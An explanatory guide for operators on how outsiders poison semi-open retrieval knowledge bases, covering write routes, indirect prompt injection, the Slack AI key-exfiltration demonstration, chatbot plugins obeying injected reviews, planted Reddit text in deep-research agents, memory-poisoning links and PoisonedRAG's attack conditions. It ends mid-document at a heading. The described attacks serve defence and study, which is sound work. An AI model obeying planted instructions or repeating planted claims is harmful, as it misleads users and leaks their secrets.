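# Semi-open knowledge bases in deployed AI: how outsiders can plant content through updates, and what operators can do

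## What a semi-open knowledge base is and how it feeds an AI system

Many AI assistants draw on stored documents as well as their training. When a user asks a question, a program searches a store of documents, called the knowledge base, and passes a few pieces of text that look relevant to a language model along with the question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Organisations use it because a model's training stops at some date and usually didn't include their internal documents.

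A knowledge base is semi-open when outsiders can contribute to it while the operator (the organisation that runs the assistant) decides what goes into the searchable copy, and when. Its content can come from support forums, product reviews, public wikis and ticket systems. Outsiders can therefore affect the assistant's answers without touching the model, by writing something that the operator's own software then adds to the searchable copy.

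In a hypothetical example, a software company runs a support assistant with a knowledge base of 50,000 passages, which are the units of text the assistant can look up. Staff wrote 8,000 of them, 30,000 come from a user forum, and a program generated the remaining 12,000 from resolved support tickets. Outsiders therefore contributed to 42,000 passages, or 84% of the total. The company receives 1,000 new contributions a day, updates the searchable copy every night, and gives the model five passages per question.

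*RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a support assistant at a Romanian government agency whose index holds 24,914 passages. Of these, 24,099 come from resolved tickets, and manuals, procedures and everything else make up the remaining 3% or so. The figures are made up, but the proportions are plausible.

### From forum post to answer

Suppose a customer of the invented company posts on Tuesday afternoon that PDF export hangs after the latest update, and that switching off one setting fixes it. The forum software saves the post in its own database with the account name and the time. Other customers can read the post immediately, but the assistant can't use it yet because it searches a separate copy.

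That night a collection job retrieves everything posted to the forum since the last run. Schedules differ between systems. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for the roughly 6,000 members of the ATLAS physics collaboration at CERN, and its pipeline refreshes wiki content once a week. Mușetoiu's system receives new tickets daily and adds them incrementally.

The job then turns the raw page into plain text, strips out boilerplate and attaches metadata, which in chATLAS includes authorship, date and working group. Some of this cleaning takes judgement. Mușetoiu's pipeline started from 21,346 resolved tickets, discarded about 30% as noise or rubber-stamp resolutions, and replaced names and identifiers in the rest with placeholders. At one point, two common Romanian words were mistakenly added to the list of usernames to mask, and the pipeline blanked them out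 everywhere for eleven days, degrading about 3,000 passages. The index stores the ingestion code's output, which can differ from the original post.

A program then cuts the documents into shorter pieces. The search represents each piece of text as one fixed-length list of numbers, and a long document on several topics loses detail when reduced to a single list. Shorter pieces lose less. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an influential paper on attacks against such systems, cuts a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 separate 100-word pieces. The pipeline in *From Issues to Insights* (2026), which handles posts from software issue trackers, lets neighbouring pieces overlap so that sentences near a cut keep their context.

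ChATLAS splits text into large pieces of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word fragment, typically three or four characters of English) and divides each into four small ones. It searches the small pieces by meaning, but gives the model the whole large piece around any match. The model therefore also receives text that did not match the question, and in a forum thread that text may be by a different person than the matching text.

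The customer's post is short and becomes one passage. A small neural network, the embedding model, converts it into its list of numbers, called an embedding: 768 numbers in chATLAS, 1,024 in Mușetoiu's system. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a question *q* and a passage *d* is the cosine of the angle between them:

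$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

Some time early on Wednesday, the job writes the embedding, the text and the metadata into the index. The post can then reach other customers through the assistant. The index itself does little to control access. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, point out that FAISS, a common library for this kind of search, does not track who owns a document or who may write one, so the software around it has to handle permissions.

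On Wednesday morning a second customer asks why her PDF export hangs. Some systems first correct the spelling or use earlier messages in the chat to fill in what "it" refers to. The same embedding model then converts the question into numbers, and the search ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. The system passes the top five to the language model, which is one in every ten thousand passages in the index. Researchers often use five as well, as in the experiments in *One Shot Dominance* (2025).

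Both chATLAS and Mușetoiu's assistant run a keyword search alongside the search by meaning, because exact product names and error codes matter in technical text. They merge the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage scores 1/(60 + its rank) on every list in which it appears, where 60 is a conventional constant, and the sum determines its place in the merged ranking. This gives a large advantage to text that matches a question in both wording and meaning. A passage ranked tenth on both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029, while one ranked first on one list and missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016.

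Finally, a program combines the operator's standing instructions, the customer's question and the selected passages into a prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that also includes the passages' source, web address and date. The model receives the prompt as text and writes an answer. In this example, it tells the second customer to switch off the setting, perhaps with a link to the thread.

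Nobody in this chain checked whether the setting fixes the export. The search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and Mohanty and colleagues note that a retriever will return any document that looks close enough, true or not. The answer was good because the person who wrote the post happened to be right. A planted post can get into an answer the same way, although it still has to rank in the top five and then affect what the model writes.

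### Closed, semi-open and open

Knowledge bases differ in who can write text that may end up in them, and in who decides what the index takes in.

| Type | Who can write | Who decides what enters the index | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Staff and people the operator has vetted | The operator | A product manual |
| Semi-open | Outsiders as well | The operator | A user forum that the operator copies into its index every night |
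| Open | Anyone | Nobody on the operator's side | The live web, reached through a search engine |

"Semi-open" is a descriptive term with no standard definition. Mohanty and colleagues use it to describe the setting of their experiments, a knowledge base that is "open or semi-open: more than one party can write to it", and they don't distinguish between the two words. Other papers describe the same situation without the term, so a search for "semi-open" will miss most of the relevant literature. *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024) refers to the "openness" of systems that draw on wikis, forums and community sites. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes enterprise portals, wikis and community forums whose content enters the knowledge base without stringent validation.

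The distinction is still useful because it shows what the operator can do. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes the usual division of control, in which the deployer controls the retriever, the model and the standing instructions, while the documents may come from editors, indexers, third parties or internal contributors. An operator with a semi-open knowledge base also controls which contributions enter the index. It can refuse a post, hold it for a few days, or remove it later.

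An assistant that searches the live web has no such gate. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report. Across 176 questions, 17–23% of the pages that three such agents retrieved came from platforms where users write the content. The agents' operators did not control what appeared there.

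Zhang and colleagues also object that studies of attacks on RAG generally assume the attacker can already write to the knowledge base, which is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores. This objection is fair for closed knowledge bases but much weaker for a support forum where anyone with an email address can register and post.

Some cases are hard to classify using the table. Hundreds of people have written the ATLAS wiki, but they belong to the collaboration, so it counts as closed, even if "vetted" means rather little in a group of 6,000. The invented company has staff articles that are closed and a forum that is not. Its knowledge base as a whole is semi-open because the assistant's search ranks all 50,000 passages together, and a forum post can push a staff article out of the top five.

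### Why operators accept outside contributions

An operator could avoid the problem by indexing nothing but its own manuals. Few would be happy with the result.

Official documentation goes stale. The ATLAS wiki has more than 35,000 pages, and people seldom revise or retire them once their writers have moved on; Egan and colleagues indexed only the 4,450 modified in the previous five years. Forums are quicker. The PDF bug shows up there on the day the update ships, while the staff article may take weeks. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) notes that retrieval lets an assistant use new information without retraining the model, but that correct answers then also depend on the integrity of the documents. Some systems add new material continuously to stay current. The malicious-request detector in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025)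 uses a knowledge base that grows from user feedback and machine-generated examples, and each new entry carries metadata such as its source, a timestamp and a confidence score.

Manuals also leave out questions that staff didn't expect customers to ask, while tickets record what customers did ask. In Mușetoiu's agency, the most useful material was in notes that technicians had attached to tickets whose official resolution was just "solved". Once the pipeline collected those notes, the share of tickets containing a database script rose from about 0.7% to about 9%. Egan and colleagues indexed 13,824 threads from their forum, which they rate highly because each thread pairs a real question with an answer that the community has validated. According to *RAGSmith* (2025), many real deployments use support tickets, chat transcripts, Slack channels and social media posts, which are very different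 from the Wikipedia text common in research.

Using existing text also saves money. The Romanian agency, for example, already had 15,073 tickets, none of them written for an assistant. Sorting good text from bad is expensive, though. Egan and colleagues knew that some older wiki pages were still valuable, but they excluded older pages by date because finding the good ones would have taken a separate study.

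Automation helps with the volume but introduces errors. Mușetoiu first had a language model write 41 summary guides from groups of similar tickets, and 23 of them contained destructive database commands that appeared in no source ticket. He discarded all 41. The replacement copies each script word for word from a real ticket, and the model writes only the explanation around it. The 12,000 ticket passages in the invented company's index also have two authors, a customer and then a program, and either can be wrong.

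When Zhang and colleagues removed user-written pages from what their web agents retrieved, the attack stopped working, but the reports got worse. Those agents could still use the rest of the web. A support assistant that gave up 84% of its passages would have only the manual, so excluding outsiders' content would probably hurt its answers more.

### Poisoned training data, poisoned knowledge bases and indirect prompt injection

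Writers often use "poisoning" for several different attacks that need different remedies. The German Federal Office for Information Security's guide for companies and public authorities, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), has separate entries for training data poisoning, knowledge poisoning and indirect prompt injection in its January 2025 version.

Poisoning training data changes the model. Developers crawl much of their training text from the public web, sometimes without thorough integrity checks. An attacker who plants text there hopes that training will build some behaviour into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. That behaviour may appear only at a particular time or in a particular setting, which makes it hard to find by testing. The operator of an assistant cannot delete the behaviour and can only switch models or wait for the developer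 to retrain.

Poisoning a knowledge base changes the text given to the model but leaves the model itself unchanged. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares what a malicious contributor can do at different stages of a model's life. A contributor to a dataset for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task) can poison the resulting model, while a contributor to a RAG system can alter the knowledge base but has no access to the process that generates the answers. The poisoned passage takes effect at the next index update, and its effect mostly ends when the operator deletes it, though stored copies of bad answers can remain. Alt and colleagues recommend RAG as a countermeasure, partly against made-up answers, but note that adopting it introduces the risk of knowledge poisoning.

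In an indirect prompt injection, the model reads instructions hidden in content that someone other than the user supplied. In one example from Alt and colleagues, the seller of a paid game uploads a 20-page datasheet to a gaming forum's database, and a sentence in the middle directs the model to recommend the game as exciting and unbeatably cheap. Teenagers who ask an assistant for a new game then get that recommendation, although free alternatives exist. The datasheet is the planted document, and the sentence inside it is the injection. A datasheet that only lied about the price would still poison the knowledge base, but it would contain no injection. Injections can also arrive in an email or on a web page that no one indexed.

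Because poisoning and injection overlap, published counts can make injection look rarer than it is. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 64 papers on attacks by the earliest point at which the attacker steps in. It put 42 papers under knowledge poisoning and one under exploiting the retrieved text. Several of the 42 describe attacks that carry commands to the model, but they fall under poisoning because the attacker had to plant the document first.

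A single post on the invented company's forum could do all of this. Suppose the post recommends a false fix that deletes customers' backups. The nightly job adds it to the index within a day, which is knowledge base poisoning. Months later, a model developer may crawl the public forum and train on the same text. If the post also includes an instruction for the assistant to send customers to an outside website, it contains an injection too. A filter that looks for instructions to the model might catch that line, but it would probably miss the false fix, which reads like ordinary customer advice.

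## Finding every route by which outsiders can write to the knowledge base

An operator can't screen text that arrives by a route nobody knows about, so the first step is to list every write route, meaning any path by which text from a person or program can reach the index. Operators usually know which sources they meant to connect. They are more likely to miss the text that comes with those sources, such as customer reviews on a product page that a crawler copies.

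### How to take the inventory

The best place to start is the index. A program wrote each passage in it, so the operator can list those programs and trace the text each one wrote back to where a person typed it. That can take several steps, since a help article may come from a program's summary of a support ticket, and the ticket may contain an email that a customer pasted in from someone else. The operator then adds every account, key and web address that could be used to write to the index, including those that never have been.

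For each route, the operator records five things:

- Who can write. "Customers" is too vague if anyone can become one by filling in a form.
- Under what identity. A throwaway email address costs an attacker almost nothing, while an employee login is hard to get.
- Who reviews the text, and whether they do so before or after it enters the index. A moderator who removes spam may well leave a false fix alone.
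- How long the text takes to reach the index. The shortest possible time matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose when to post.
- Whose answers draw on it.

For the invented software company, the result might look like this:

| Route | Who can write | Identity | Review | Time until the assistant can use it | Whose answers draw on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff articles (8,000 passages) | Support writers | Company login | An editor, before publication | Up to a day | Every customer's |
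| User forum (30,000) | Anyone who registers | Email address | Volunteer moderators, after posting | Minutes to a day | Every customer's |
| Ticket summaries (12,000) | Any customer, through a program | Customer account, which the summary omits | A support agent closes the ticket, but nobody reads the summary | Up to a day after the ticket closes | Every customer's |
| Outside feeds and crawled sites | Nobody yet, as the company has none | – | – | – | – |
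| Assistant memory, stored outside the index | The customer, and whoever wrote the text or links the customer brings into the chat | Customer account | Nobody | Immediate | That customer's |
| Direct writes to the index | The nightly job, two administrators, and anyone a faulty check lets in | Keys and administrator logins | Nobody | Immediate | Every customer's |

The forum posts and ticket summaries make up most of the index, and no employee reads them before they enter it. The summaries are arguably worse, because they look more official and the company has no record of whose words they contain. The empty row for feeds stays in because somebody will probably want to add one eventually and will then have to fill in the row.

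The company should fill in the table by testing, since settings pages and documentation can be wrong. Someone can run the crawler on a few pages and read what it collects, and can use an ordinary account to try to write to another user's test collection.

Each of the five kinds of route other than staff articles has had problems. Most of the cases below are demonstrations by researchers or reported flaws with no known misuse. The observed attempts are those Microsoft counted in email links and those Reddit moderators reported.

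### The operator's own pages and channels

Small businesses often get their chatbot from a plugin that connects their website to a commercial language model for a small fee. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 of these plugins. They found the plugins' code on 10,417 websites in a public copy of the web from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025. Of 200 sites they checked by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

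Most of the plugins have a scraper, a program that collects text from the owner's website so that the chatbot can answer from it. The researchers installed each plugin on a test site, and the scrapers of 15 plugins collected third-party text along with the owner's. These scrapers mostly strip out the HTML structure, which separates the product description from the reviews, and keep all the visible words. Many plugins scrape the site again on a schedule, and at least one can also copy the page a visitor is viewing into the chatbot's prompt. On a site that uses that option, a new review can affect an answer as soon as it appears on the page.

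To see whether this happened on real sites, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin, 36 of which displayed customer reviews or comments. They asked each of those 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 gave details from the reviews. That is 13% of the sample, or 36% of the shops that displayed reviews. The true share for this plugin is probably higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. The share could be quite different for other plugins.

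Nobody planted anything in these shops, so the 13% measures exposure, not misuse. An operator can also use this method by picking a detail that only an outsider wrote and asking the assistant about it.

#### What authority the text arrives with

How the software presents a review to the model is a separate problem from collecting it. Chat models receive text as messages, each labelled with a role. The system role holds the operator's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person types, the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies, and the tool role holds search results and other program output. Retrieved text belongs in the tool role, because developers train models to give tool messages the least authority and system messages the most, a scheme called the instruction hierarchy.

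Only one of the 15 plugins put retrieved text there. Seven inserted it as system messages, four as the assistant's messages and three as the user's. The seven that used system messages were the worst cases, because they gave a stranger's review the same authority as the shop owner's instructions. The researchers inferred the role for most of the commercial plugins by questioning the chatbot, so a few of these labels could be wrong.

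Kaya and colleagues then measured how much this matters. They built a copy of a typical chatbot with 35 product pages from a maker of water bottles. To one page they added a comment directing the chatbot to search the web for a competitor and show the results, worded so that the chatbot's search of its knowledge base would find it. A simulated customer then asked an innocent question about the product. They ran this test on 11 models, ten times for each combination of settings.

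When the system prompt was loosely written and the retrieved text was appended to it, the chatbot obeyed the comment in 41% of runs on average. When the same text was in the tool role instead, the chatbot obeyed in 13%. A stricter system prompt lowered the two rates to 35% and 6%. Tagging the retrieved text as data helped some models but did little for others.

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku never obeyed the comment in any setting, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed it in all ten runs in the loosest setting. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better or worse. But the choice of role is part of the plugins' software design, so switching to a newer model doesn't correct it.

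The researchers also found that eight plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. A visitor could therefore forge earlier messages, including system messages in most cases. When role boundaries broke down like this, injected prompts made chatbots do unauthorised tasks such as writing code in 25–100% of cases, compared with 0–25% when the boundaries held. This flaw becomes a way to write to the knowledge base if the operator saves conversations or turns them into articles, since the forged messages could be included.

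An owner who hears about a strange answer will usually struggle to trace it, because only two of the 15 plugins show owners which passages the chatbot retrieved. Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the two most widely used plugins about the risk from scraped text, but neither had acted by the time the paper came out.

#### Separating customers' text from the owner's

As a remedy, the researchers built a prototype called UGCBuster (UGC means user-generated content). It relies on websites usually keeping comments and reviews in their own HTML containers. The program groups the text on a page by its position in the HTML, then uses a language model to identify groups that look like user content, based on signs such as usernames, timestamps and question-and-answer threads. It widens each match to the highest container that the matching pieces share, merges any that overlap, and gives the site's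 developer a list with confidence scores. The developer can then leave those containers out of the chatbot's knowledge base, review them, or include them with stricter formatting.

The researchers checked the program by hand on three pages from each of ten shops. It found the right containers every time, with one false alarm, and cost about five cents a page. But thirty pages is a small test, and nobody tried to fool the program. It also doesn't help an operator that wants its customers' content in the index.

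The invented company can keep comments on the public page out of the pipeline without such a tool if its nightly job takes each staff article from the editing system where staff write it.

#### When private and public text meet

Slack's experience in August 2024 shows why the last column of the inventory, whose answers draw on a route, matters. Slack AI answers questions using a company's workplace messages. For each member, it searched every public channel in the workspace, including those the member had never joined. Any member could create a public channel and post in it.

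*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a disclosure by the security firm PromptArmor, describes an attack through a public Slack channel. The attacker creates the channel, which has no other members, and posts an instruction for Slack AI there. A colleague who has stored an API key (a password that programs use) in a private channel later asks Slack AI for it. The search retrieves both the key and the planted message. In the demonstration, Slack AI then shows a false error message with a link to log in again. The link contains the key, and clicking it would send the key to the attacker.

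The answer cited only the private channel, so the colleague had no reason to suspect anyone else's message. In a second demonstration, which produced a phishing link, the assistant did cite the planted post. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random. Operators therefore can't rely on citations to show which routes an answer's content came through.

Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting all members search public channels was intended. The second point was true but didn't address the complaint. The attacker didn't need access to the private channel, because the assistant put text from the public and private channels in one prompt. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a fix the day after PromptArmor published, and that the attacker had to belong to the same workspace.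 According to Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*, Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, so the case counts as a demonstration.

On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack also began to include uploaded files and connected drives in the assistant's answers. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that the same attack would work through a PDF that an employee downloads and then uploads to Slack. The PDF's author would not need a Slack account. A list of who can write to the knowledge base therefore has to include the author of any file that an employee might share.

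### Public sources that crawlers and feeds collect

Some operators index copies of outside material, such as vendor pages, security advisories, popular threads or a snapshot of Wikipedia. Each source has its own writers and reviewers, whom the operator doesn't control. Outsiders may be able to add text even to a reputable site, for example through a comment section.

An attacker who targets public sources must guess which page a system will use. Zhang and colleagues found that deep-research agents make this easier by retrieving the same user-written pages for different questions on a topic. They grouped their 176 questions into 11 topics. For each of the three agents, at least ten topics had user-written pages that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different product-comparison questions. An attacker can therefore pick a page without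 knowing how anyone will phrase their question.

The researchers simulated the attack with software between the agent and the search engine, so they posted nothing on the live web. For each topic, the software altered the search result for the most frequently retrieved user-written page, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business. The agents received the altered result in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented name. The rate that matters to an attacker is the mention rate across all runs, which was 22–37%.

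In one test, the agents also had access to entire Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with about 130 planted words. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 18–31% of reports. The subject made a large difference. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared often, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of reports, even when the agent had received the text. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might repeat planted text less often.

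For two commercial systems, the researchers could only count citations. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. The gap may come from how each system searches or selects citations, so it does not show that either one would resist the attack.

After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said people were already trying this attack, and they changed how they moderate. Zhang and colleagues give no count of these accounts, and nobody knows how many attempts succeeded. The researchers then simulated the attack on 460 questions adapted from such communities, and in 46 of its reports the agent mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

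Automatic screening for odd-looking text didn't help much. The planted text was on average more fluent than ordinary user posts, so a filter for clumsy writing would remove genuine posts first. Dropping user-written pages did work. On the one agent where the researchers tried it, the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although they doubt that the score reflects what first-hand experience adds to a report.

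These agents searched the live web, but an operator that copies popular threads into its index takes in the same text and may keep it longer. If Reddit moderators delete a planted comment, the operator's copy stays until the next update that handles deletions.

#### False guidance for security agents

*Poisoned Playbooks* examines AI security agents, which act on what they retrieve. These agents investigate software vulnerabilities and often rely on write-ups that strangers publish on blogs, forums and code-sharing sites. The researchers wrote false write-ups, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and tested whether these would change an agent's plan. In a typical one, they acknowledged that a type of vulnerability exists but claimed that some protection makes it impossible to exploit. An agent that accepts this claim will dismiss a real vulnerability.

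They tested this on training exercises and on 11 real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, which security researchers have documented thoroughly. It adopted the false claims about seven newer ones. An earlier model also adopted the false claim about the eleventh, in the database software Redis, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to detect the error.

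The researchers explain the pattern by what the agent can check. Agents reliably rejected claims that the source code in front of them contradicted. When the code didn't settle the question, the outcome depended on what the model had learned in training. The most dangerous claims were about how an outside component behaves when it runs, because the agent could neither look up nor recall the answer. In the training exercises, every model the researchers tried, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, adopted such claims when no other write-up competed with the false one.

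This explanation is plausible, but the researchers assigned the real vulnerabilities to levels partly by looking at which claims the agent had adopted, so the levels aren't an independent prediction of the results. The tests were all demonstrations, run on a private copy of a library of 8,651 write-ups, and the researchers withheld correct write-ups where necessary so that the false one stood alone. Having only a false write-up is realistic for a vulnerability that became public yesterday, but much less so for an old one.

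The finding applies fairly directly to the support assistant. On the day of a release, one forum post may be the only text about a new error, so nothing else in the index can contradict it. The inventory should therefore mark the routes that often supply the only passage on a subject.

Developers of such agents have given attackers little attention. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies on using AI to collect and analyse public information. The agent systems in those studies had been tested only under benign conditions.

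### Articles that a program writes from tickets and chats

This route is easy to overlook because the operator's own software produces the final text. A customer describes a problem in a ticket, a support agent replies, and a program turns the exchange into a help article. The article reads like the company's own documentation, but some of its claims may come directly from the customer.

The support agent's involvement is only a weak form of review. Suppose a customer writes that the export problem went away after they deleted a certain folder, and thanks the agent for the help. The agent closes the ticket because the customer is happy. Nobody has tested whether deleting the folder is safe, but the program now has a problem, a solution and a ticket marked as resolved. An attacker could open and resolve such a ticket almost alone.

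Programs can also add dangerous content without any attacker, as happened with the Romanian agency's first generated guides. The record should therefore distinguish what the customer wrote, what the support agent wrote and what the program added. Kaya and colleagues found chatbots on live sites that revealed email addresses and past customer-service interactions, which shows that text from support conversations does reach them. Those were privacy leaks, not planted text, but anything a stranger writes in a support conversation could reach a chatbot the same way.

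Chats with the assistant create a loop. A planted forum post leads to a wrong answer, the customer accepts it, and the program turns the chat into a new article. The index now contains the false claim twice, apparently from two sources, and deleting the forum post removes only one of them. The simplest way to prevent this is to exclude the assistant's answers from the material the program uses to write articles. If the operator wants to use them, each article needs a link to the passages the answer was based on.

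### Assistant memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style or project details, and use them in later conversations. Anything that can change this memory can affect future answers, even if the knowledge base stays the same.

The best evidence of real use comes from Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). The company's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. The link usually sat behind a button that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts put entire marketing texts into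 memory.

All 31 were real businesses, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. One was a security vendor. Free tools that generate these buttons are marketed as a way to get AI to cite a website more often, which probably explains why companies with no particular skill in attacking software were doing this.

Microsoft counted attempts, and does not report how many users clicked or how many assistants stored the text. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It also looked only at links in email, so the total on the web could be much larger. Microsoft sells products that detect such links, which gives it a reason to stress the problem, but the prompts it published clearly show that companies were trying to get assistants to store their text.

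The method requires a click and affects one user at a time, so it is less powerful than a planted passage in a shared index, which can reach every customer who asks a related question. The difference disappears if an operator gives a whole team or all its customers one shared memory. Anyone who can chat with the assistant could then write text that turns up in other people's answers, and the last column of the table would change from "that customer's" to "every customer's".

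Memory can also pick up text from the other routes. Microsoft lists hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages as another way to change what an assistant remembers. At the invented company, a forum post could enter a conversation as a retrieved passage and cause the assistant to store something in its memory for that customer. Even if the company deleted the post the next day, the stored text would remain. The inventory should therefore list memory as a separate store, in its own row, and note which other routes can reach it.

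### Faulty access checks

The routes described so far work more or less as their designers intended, but the last kind exists because of a bug. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2710* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes such a bug in Open WebUI, a program that people install to chat with language models and search their own documents.

Open WebUI stores each user's documents in a collection. One of its functions fetches a web page or a YouTube video and saves the text to a collection that the caller names. The function checked that the caller was logged in, but not that they were allowed to write to that collection. It also replaced the existing contents by default. Anyone with an ordinary account could therefore replace another user's searchable documents with text they had chosen. The other user's questions would then retrieve the attacker's text.

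An attacker needed to know the collection's identifier, a long string that nobody would guess. According to OSV, a separate flaw made these identifiers easy to obtain. OSV's entry, published on 13 July 2026, rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10 and lists version 0.9.0 as the first with a fix. It describes how an attack would work but mentions no actual misuse.

An attacker who used the default setting would destroy the original documents, and their owner might notice quickly when the assistant could no longer answer ordinary questions. It would be much harder to spot an attacker who only added a few passages.

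Such a knowledge base is meant to be closed, with each user writing only to their own collection. The bug let anyone with an account write to it, and a list of intended sources would not have revealed this. An operator can look for this type of flaw by creating two ordinary test accounts and trying to write from one to the other's collection through every function that saves text, including functions that import web pages or files and those in older versions of the interface that are still running. The test is worth repeating after each upgrade, since a new import function can reintroduce the flaw.

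## How planted text changes answers without access to the model

After planted text enters the index, it must still rank high enough to be retrieved and then change the model's answer. Experiments since 2024 have shown that an attacker can achieve both without access to the model.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and power

Most of these experiments use some version of the threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do) from *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 preprint published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker picks one or more questions and a wrong answer for each. At the invented company, the question might be why PDF export hangs, and the wrong answer might be that customers need a plug-in that the attacker wrote.

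The attacker can add a limited number of passages to the knowledge base but can't delete or edit anyone else's, so the correct passages remain and compete with the planted ones. The attacker also has no access to the model, the search or the operator's standing instructions. Someone with a forum account is in roughly this position.

The attacker knows the question but can't see the stored passages or the model's weights. In *PoisonedRAG* the attacker also can't put questions to the assistant. Papers differ most in how much the attacker knows about the retriever, the part of the system that ranks passages. In the black-box setting the attacker knows nothing about it, while in the white-box setting the attacker has a full copy and can compute how close any text is to any question. The white-box setting is plausible because many systems use embedding models that anyone can download, as NVIDIA's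 ChatRTX did by default.

In symbols, let *D* be the knowledge base and *P* the set of planted passages. For a question *q*, let *R*ₖ(*q*, *D*) be the *k* passages that the search returns, and let *G* be the model's answer. With *M* questions *q*₁ to *q*_M, wrong answers *y*₁ to *y*_M and a limit of *B* planted passages, the attacker tries to maximise

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\,G\big(q_i,\;R_k(q_i,\,D\cup P)\big)=y_i\,\big]\qquad\text{subject to } |P|\le B$$

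The bracket is 1 if the assistant gives the wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the result is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the attacker gets the answer they wanted. The formula uses the union *D* ∪ *P* because the attacker can only add to *D*.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

If the search returns none of the planted passages for a question, the model receives the same prompt it would have received without the attack, and any change in its answer is due to chance. For the attack to affect the answer, at least one planted passage must therefore rank in the top *k* results. *PoisonedRAG* calls this the retrieval condition.

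The model must also adopt the claim once it has read it, which is the generation condition. The researchers define it strictly: the model should give the wrong answer when the planted passage is the only text it receives. They reason that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. Ignoring the rare case where the model would have given the attacker's answer anyway,

$$\Pr(\text{success})\approx\Pr(\text{retrieved})\times\Pr(\text{adopted}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

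*PoisonedRAG* includes attacks that satisfy only one condition, to check that both matter. Planted copies of the bare question filled the top five search results but produced the wrong answer only 2–6% of the time. Text optimised only to steer the model almost never reached the top five and succeeded in 1–2% of cases.

They also planted plain false statements without doing anything to help the search find them. On one set of questions, these statements filled 48% of the top five search results and succeeded 69% of the time. On another, they filled 99% and succeeded every time. An ordinary false post on the right topic can therefore meet both conditions.

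#### What it takes to rank

A single planted passage is retrieved if it scores higher than the lowest-ranked genuine passage that would otherwise be retrieved. Suppose the five best genuine passages about the PDF bug score 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66 for a customer's question. One planted passage must then score above 0.66 to take one of the five places. More generally, if the genuine scores in descending order are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, an attacker who wants *m* of the *k* places needs *m* planted passages that all score above *s*ₖ₋ₘ₊₁. The threshold is 0.74 for three of the five places and 0.82, the best genuine score, for all five.

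This ranking depends on the embedding model, not the language model. Embedding models all do much the same job, so text that closely resembles the question will score well on nearly any of them. In *PoisonedRAG*, black-box attackers' texts filled 89–100% of the top five places on average with each of three retrievers.

Knowing the retriever did not raise attackers' success rates with PaLM 2, the main model in the tests. White-box attackers, who had this knowledge, got slightly more of their passages into the top five with the default retriever, 94–100% instead of 89–100%. But their success rates with PaLM 2 were 97%, 94% and 90% on the three sets of questions, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for attackers who didn't know the retriever. The researchers suspect that optimising the text for the search slightly damaged its meaning. An operator who keeps the name of its embedding model secret probably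 gains little against an attacker who knows the question.

#### Why the model believes it

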